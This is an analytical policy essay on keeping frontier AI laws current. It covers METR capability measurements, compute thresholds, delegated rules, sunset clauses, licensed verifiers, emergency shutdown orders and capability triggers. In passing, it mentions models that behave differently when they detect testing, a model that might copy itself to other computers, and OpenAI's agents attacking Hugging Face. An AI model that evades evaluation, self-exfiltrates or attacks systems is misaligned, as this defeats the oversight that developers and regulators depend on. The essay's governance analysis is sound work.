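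Individual models provide a rough check on these trends. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. GPT-4, the most capable model on the list when Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, could complete tasks of about 4 minutes. GPT-5.2, released shortly before SB 53 took effect, could complete tasks of about 6 hours. That is a 90-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, close to the 6.3 in the table's fastest column.

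### What the doublings can't show

A doubling in a model's time horizon measures how much AI has changed, but doesn't directly show whether the law needs to change. If the horizon goes from two hours to four, the same rule against discrimination should still apply to an employer who uses the model to rank job applicants. A duty to publish a safety framework for every new frontier model can last through six doublings without amendment, because it covers each new model as it arrives.

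Laws that depend on a fixed number are more vulnerable. A single doubling could also matter more than the previous five if it enabled a model to copy itself to another company's computers. The calculation gives every doubling the same weight, so it can't be used to identify which doubling that would be.

METR's measurements are also least reliable for the most capable models, which lawmakers care about most. The method needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and METR is running out of tasks that the most capable models can't do. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated".

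The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, but Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, more than would occur between SB 53's introduction and its taking effect at any of the three rates. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote. METR gave a similar warning about Claude Mythos Preview, which managed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

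There is also a dispute about whether these tasks resemble real work, since they are well defined, self-contained and easy to mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts built on such tests with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can manage in messy everyday work are much shorter than the forecasts imply. The length of task that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted.

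METR published contrary evidence on 5 November, after its researchers had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

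METR's investigation relied on a benchmark index that also favours tasks with clear answers, so METR and Naam can both be right. AI may be improving faster on well-defined problems than on ordinary office work. The well-defined problems may matter more to lawmakers worried about loss of control. An AI agent trying to break into a computer can easily tell whether it has succeeded, and it doesn't need to understand office politics.

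The report on Anthropic also suggests why legislators may recognise an acceleration late. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, anyone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. The change became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. A legislature without its own access to such data has to rely on METR's judgement.

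### What bill counts measure

Counts of bills, however, give the impression that legislatures are rushing to regulate AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 131 new state AI laws in 2025, about 12% of the bills introduced. The association wants a single set of federal rules, so it had an interest in reporting a large number.

Academic counts cover different things but also show growth. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* reports that Stanford University's AI Index found 59 AI-related federal regulations in 2024, up from 25 in 2023. The post's own data show that regulatory events of any kind rose from 0.15 per month before ChatGPT's release to one per month afterwards.

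Few of the state laws concern existential risk. The trade association published its analysis in November 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. Kathy Hochul did not sign the RAISE Act until December, so California's SB 53 may be the only one of the 131 laws that places safety duties on frontier developers. Such a count would also rank a state with ten deepfake laws above a state with one strict frontier law.

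The LessWrong post also compares growth rates. The share of American businesses using AI rose 8.4-fold, from 5.2% in January 2023 to 43.8% in September 2025, while the number of binding rules rose 2.4-fold. This difference doesn't show that legislatures are falling further behind, because one rule can apply to any number of users.

Knowing whether the laws reduce harm would be more useful, but the post argues that most indexes of AI governance don't measure this. For loss of control, it would be hard to measure, because if no catastrophe happens, the law may have worked or the danger may never have been real.

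### Fast and slow precedents

Legislatures sometimes act within weeks. The cases below start from different kinds of event, so the comparison is only rough.

| Law | Starting point | End point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Coronavirus Act | Introduced 19 March 2020 | Royal assent 25 March 2020 | 6 days |
| US CARES Act, on pandemic relief | National emergency declared 13 March 2020 | Signed 27 March 2020 | 14 days |
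| US bank rescue | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | Signed 3 October 2008 | 18 days |
| US Atomic Energy Act | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Signed 1 August 1946 | 360 days |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Proposed 25 January 2012 | Applied from 25 May 2018 | 2,312 days |
| US Air Commerce Act | First powered flight, 1903 | Enacted 1926 | 23 years |

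The financial and pandemic laws followed shocks that legislators could see. The House rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, share prices fell sharply, and four days later it passed a revised version. These laws also mainly spent public money or gave ministers and officials broad temporary powers, which governments can do without first agreeing on technical standards. Most of the businesses affected wanted the help, whereas an AI safety law imposes costs on companies that can afford to fight it.

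The Atomic Energy Act is the closest precedent for existential risk, because legislators knew that the technology could destroy cities. Congress argued for months over whether the military or civilians should control nuclear technology. But the government had built the bomb in secret and owned the main facilities, so there was no private nuclear industry to lobby against the bill. By contrast, private companies own the leading AI models and employ most of the people who understand them.

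Legislating quickly also had drawbacks. The 1946 act kept nuclear technology under government control, and Congress had to rewrite it in 1954 to let private companies build power stations. One commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, 33 years passed before the United States had an independent nuclear safety regulator. On the three measures above, the act was passed quickly and fitted the technology of its day, but lawmakers were slow to correct it.

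The opposite happened with data protection. The EU took more than six years to bring the GDPR into application, but Italy's data protection authority later used it to block ChatGPT temporarily, about 120 days after OpenAI released it. The post also traces China's quick rules on generative AI to its earlier rules on algorithms, and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI to the Defense Production Act of 1950. It concludes that existing legal powers are the most consistent predictor of a short lag. This conclusion rests on the same small and uneven dataset, but the individual cases support it.

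A regulator's legal powers have to cover the problem, though. Italy's regulator could use the GDPR to act on how OpenAI handled personal data, but not to demand proof that a model would obey a command to shut down.

The fast cases had either a visible shock or suitable powers already in place, and the laws passed after shocks left much of the detail to officials. Some of the fast cases also had few organised opponents. Frontier AI had none of these advantages in Congress in 2026. A shock is not always enough, because legislators did nothing after some shocks, which a list of fast laws leaves out. Congress has so far done nothing in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

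American aviation is a more hopeful precedent in one respect, because the industry itself lobbied for federal regulation. It believed that aircraft could not reach their commercial potential until flying was safer. Leading AI companies also ask for national rules, but they have less commercial need for them, because nervous passengers could refuse to fly, whereas nobody can opt out of the risk from a model still in training.

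## Writing AI laws that can be updated

Legislators can't foresee what AI systems will do in three years, but they can decide in advance who may change a law and on what grounds. A regulator with the power to change a number or a test in the law can do so within months, while an amending act has to clear every veto point again. The table lists the main tools that legislators have used or proposed for AI.

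| Tool | Who acts | On what information | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable compute threshold | A regulator, or the legislature on its advice | Estimates of how much computation developers use | Months for a regulator, about a year for a legislature |
| Delegated rule | A regulator or other executive body | Consultations, company reports, technical advice | Months to years |
| Sunset or review clause | The legislature | A scheduled report, or the approach of the expiry date | On a fixed date |
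| Published safety framework | The developer | Its own tests | Days to weeks |
| Licensed outside verifier | A private assessor with a state licence | The model and the company's records | Weeks, or continuously |
| Emergency order | A minister or senior official | Evidence of imminent danger | Hours to days |
| Capability trigger | A tester, whose result activates duties already in the law | Test results | As soon as the result is known |

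### How compute thresholds age

The EU sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, and California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. Such thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider when it reviews the state's definitions. The criteria include whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can check the result. A threshold based on computation is simple and easy for developers to predict, but it is hard for outsiders to check because most developers of well-known commercial models keep the amount they use secret, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out. All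 counts of models above such a threshold are therefore estimates.

| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| July 2026 | – | A handful |
| 2027 (forecast) | – | About 30 |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 (range 103 to 306) | 81 (range 45 to 148) |
| 2030 (forecast) | – | More than 200 |

The figures for 2025 and 2028 come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which extrapolates past growth and gives 90% confidence intervals. The other figures come from Crowell & Moring, who cite unnamed analysts. In April 2025 the EU's threshold captured about 15 times as many models as the American one. If the median forecasts are right, it will capture about twice as many as the American one by the end of 2028.

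The amount of computation used to train leading models has also grown. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) described 10^26 to 10^27 operations as above the frontier. By late 2026, the leading models were near 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A threshold of 10^26 now also covers models trained with about a tenth of the computation used for the leading ones.

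While more ordinary models rise above a fixed threshold, dangerous ones can fall below it. Better data, algorithms and model designs let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose that a model today needs 2 × 10^26 operations before it can help a novice make a pathogen, and that better methods cut this to a third every year. The time until such a model falls below a threshold is:

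years = log(computation needed now ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

For the American threshold, this gives log 2 ÷ log 3, or 0.63 years (under eight months). For the EU's, it gives log 20 ÷ log 3, or 2.7 years. If efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, the answers would be 1 year and 4.3 years.

Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it do more computation for each answer. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train stays below the American threshold however long it spends on a problem, although it may solve much harder problems in an hour than in a second. In June 2025, nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his expert group noted the industry's shift to this method, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

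These two ways a threshold can become outdated require opposite corrections, so a single threshold can't address both. If a law targets the newest models because nobody can predict their behaviour, lawmakers should raise the threshold as the most advanced models improve. If it targets a particular danger, such as pathogen design, they should lower the threshold as that capability becomes cheaper to develop.

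*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats computation as a first filter for picking out models that need closer examination. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, Newsom's experts also wanted lawmakers to consider a model's assessed risks and how widely people use it. The EU does something similar by letting the Commission itself designate a model as a systemic risk, under the rules reproduced by PPC Land (2025).

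### Who may change the number

Article 51 of the AI Act, as printed on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on an update. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. These experts also wanted developers to be able to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses a systemic risk.

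The Commission's priorities in February 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and in July the threshold was still 10^25. The procedure can't explain a delay this long. The Commission may have been reluctant to choose between releasing some models from safety duties and leaving a growing number of companies under them.

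Raising a threshold can go wrong too. In 2010 the US Congress put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, and in 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers, but also found that the lighter approach after 2018 had made supervision less effective.

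California's legislators have twice considered letting officials change the definition of a covered model. SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition by regulation every year from 2027, with a new board's approval, according to the California Legislature's text. If the agency missed its first deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force, according to AGORA's copy, so a delay could not have caused the law to lapse.

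An early draft of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. Legislators removed it and asked the Department of Technology for an annual report instead, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt the report's recommendations.

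If the department recommends a new threshold on that date, legislators could pass a bill by September 2027, and an ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028. At the rate METR found for models since 2023, AI's time horizon would double 2.8 times in that year. A two-thirds vote in each chamber could shorten the delay by making the bill effective at once. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, prefers SB 53 to SB 1047, but its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* still argues that SB 53's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

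The Trump administration gave officials far more freedom. According to Crowell & Moring, its order on voluntary checks of frontier models contains no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count. The director can respond immediately to a more efficient model, but developers can't calculate in advance whether their next model will be covered.

### The objections to delegation

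Delegation moves decisions from elected lawmakers to officials and experts whom voters can't remove. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that a critic of the FRONTIER Act complained in July 2026 that the regulator could change the Act's thresholds. Such critics fear that officials could use this power against open models, which anyone can download and modify. Mowshowitz replies that no bill can both guarantee the freedom to release any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. He is right, but that doesn't settle who should decide which models are too dangerous.

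Legislators can limit the power they give away by stating its purpose, setting a range for the threshold and keeping a right to object. Either the European Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold. The US Congress can overturn a new federal rule by a simple majority in each chamber, although the president can veto this. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress has to spell out any power it wants an AI regulator to have.

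The objection to delegation is weakest for technical details. Officials can study whether a threshold of 10^25 or 3 × 10^25 operations better identifies the models that need testing, and few legislators would want to. The objection is stronger for political questions, such as how much risk of catastrophe people should accept in return for AI's benefits. Knowing more about AI gives nobody a better claim to answer that question, and legislators who tell a regulator to keep risk "reasonable" are delegating that choice as well.

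Officials may also do too little. Mowshowitz points out that the FRONTIER Act would make one under secretary at the Commerce Department responsible for enforcement. If that person wasn't interested, nobody else could enforce the duties, because the July version would also have stopped the states from doing so.

Companies object that frequent changes are expensive, particularly for small developers. In October 2026 David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, attacked a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he said Anthropic had written. He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His complaint is plausible for a law that uses computation alone, since ordinary models will use as much computation in a few years as frontier models do today. Lawmakers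 can largely address it by exempting companies with low revenue, as the three states' laws do for most duties. They can also reduce the cost of changes by updating thresholds on the same date each year and giving developers time to prepare.

### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a stated date unless legislators renew it. The clause is meant to make them reconsider the law, but the result depends on who has the votes when the date arrives. Congress let a ten-year ban on many semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004, although gun violence had not ended. In 2006, it made most of the temporary surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 permanent.

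A sunset clause on an AI safety duty would help the duty's opponents, who would only need to block its renewal. Sunset clauses make more sense for provisions that remove protections or give officials exceptional power. Britain's Coronavirus Act is a good model. The House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary powers, and most of them expired after two years.

Even then, the date has to suit the pace of the technology. Utah's Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year federal preemption of state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At METR's rate for models since 2023, the time horizon would double more than eight times in three years.

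A review clause is milder because it requires only a report. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Legislators can ignore such reports, but this would be harder if a recommendation took effect automatically unless they voted against it within, say, 90 days. The EU's delegated acts work in much the same way.

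### Safety frameworks that developers update

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers can also change the frameworks at any time, which lets them respond faster than a regulator could when their own researchers find a weakness.

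*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends an approach in which AI companies design their own precautions and disclose evidence about them, the government checks their claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. The paper favors this approach because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise and nobody knows yet which rules would work.

Companies that set their own tests can make them easy. Banking regulators ran into this problem after a 2004 international agreement, Basel II, let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed as protection against losses. After the financial crisis, regulators found that different banks produced very different figures for similar assets. They later agreed that a bank's own model can't reduce its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, below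 72.5% of what a standard formula gives.

California may do something similar with AI. In November 2026, a report for Newsom recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would still write their own procedures, but those could not fall below the baseline.

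The events behind the report show how quickly a flexible law can change. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI could have added this requirement to its own framework immediately, but only a law would also bind its competitors.

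On 18 September Newsom asked state agencies to recommend changes, including wider reporting of loss-of-control incidents, because the existing law covered so few of them. He gave the agencies until 16 November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Their report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring developers to disclose how much computation they use to automate AI research, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Officials and experts took only two months to work out what to change, but nearly five months after the attack no new requirement had taken effect.

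### Outside verifiers

The same report recommends that companies submit to examination by licensed private assessors. The assessors would turn the state's standards into tests, examine models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An assessor can replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law.

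The main weakness of audits is that the company being checked usually pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

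The US Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. They knew the aircraft best, but their company wanted it approved quickly. The aircraft's flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

California's report suggests that the state could assign assessors itself and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. This would address the pressure that Saurous described, but not a shortage of agreed methods. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members would face such audits, told a panel in December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. Keith reports that Schruers suggested drawing on standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. That is sensible for records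 and security procedures, but for loss of control it could mean waiting for a standard that nobody knows how to write. No government has yet tested a compulsory licensing scheme for verifiers of frontier models.

### Emergency orders

An emergency power lets officials respond to a danger that legislators didn't foresee. UA.News describes how California's proposed version would work:

1. Officials obtain compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model.
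2. They order the least restrictive measure that would remove the danger, which could be a complete shutdown.
3. The order takes effect at once, though the developer can ask a court to suspend it.
4. Officials lift the order when the imminent danger has passed.
5. The state's emergency office investigates and updates its safety guidance.

The federal FRONTIER Act would grant a similar power. Both proposals address the fear of arbitrary government by letting courts review orders. Trump's informal interventions did not clearly allow such review.

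The power would be useful only if officials learned about the danger in time. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash but more than four months after the first. They could have acted sooner but had judged the aircraft safe to fly. An AI regulator might not have an earlier accident to learn from, and a shutdown order can't recall a model whose weights someone has already copied. California's report therefore also recommends requiring developers to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down. Neither shutdown orders nor these demonstrations have a track record with frontier AI yet.

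### Duties triggered by capability

A law can also base a company's duties on what its models can do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe how this might work if governments ever need to slow AI development. Officials would first specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

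This design costs companies little if the feared capability never appears, and it doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper. But it depends on good measurements. If a duty applied once a model's time horizon reached 16 hours, METR's range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would leave it unclear whether the duty applied to that model. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

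Test results also come late. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training, but discovers a dangerous capability only once the model has it. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring tests during training and making the rules apply at a capability level well below the dangerous one.

Company safety frameworks already use capability triggers, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on computation and revenue. EU law treats a model as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it has them if its computation passes a threshold. But the Commission gave low priority to developing its criteria for systemic risk in 2026, LexisNexis reports, so in practice the EU still depends heavily on the computation threshold.

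### Banning a whole class of systems

One reason supporters favor a permanent ban on superintelligence is that lawmakers wouldn't need to set a new threshold every time developers found a better training method. Developers would also have no safety framework to weaken or verifier to pressure.

Britain tried using a broad definition to keep its drug laws up to date. Chemists were altering molecules faster than ministers could ban each new one, so the Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 prohibited supplying almost any substance that affects the mind, with exemptions for alcohol, caffeine, medicines and a few others. The government no longer had to name each new drug, but people began to dispute which substances the definition covered. Two trials over nitrous oxide collapsed in 2017 because the gas is also used in medicine. The Court of Appeal then ruled that the ban could apply to it, but in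 2023 the government still banned nitrous oxide by name.

"Superintelligence" is harder to define than a psychoactive substance, because scientists can test what a drug does to the body. The Sanders–Casar bill, for instance, might cover models already on sale. A ban on recursive self-improvement would also be hard to word, although the term looks more specific. The Governor of California's announcement describes it as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". A company could avoid a ban in those terms by having one employee approve each design. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would prohibit work that leading laboratories already do every day.

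Supporters can reply that courts routinely apply vague terms such as negligence, and that an overly broad ban is a smaller mistake than an overly narrow one. This argument is stronger for fines or licence conditions than for prison sentences, since people should be able to tell in advance whether they are committing a serious crime.

California's report recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement rather than an outright ban. Lori Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act also treats self-improvement as a separate category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Officials could adjust a cap based on how much of the research AI does, but they would have to decide how to measure that share and revise the limit as methods changed.
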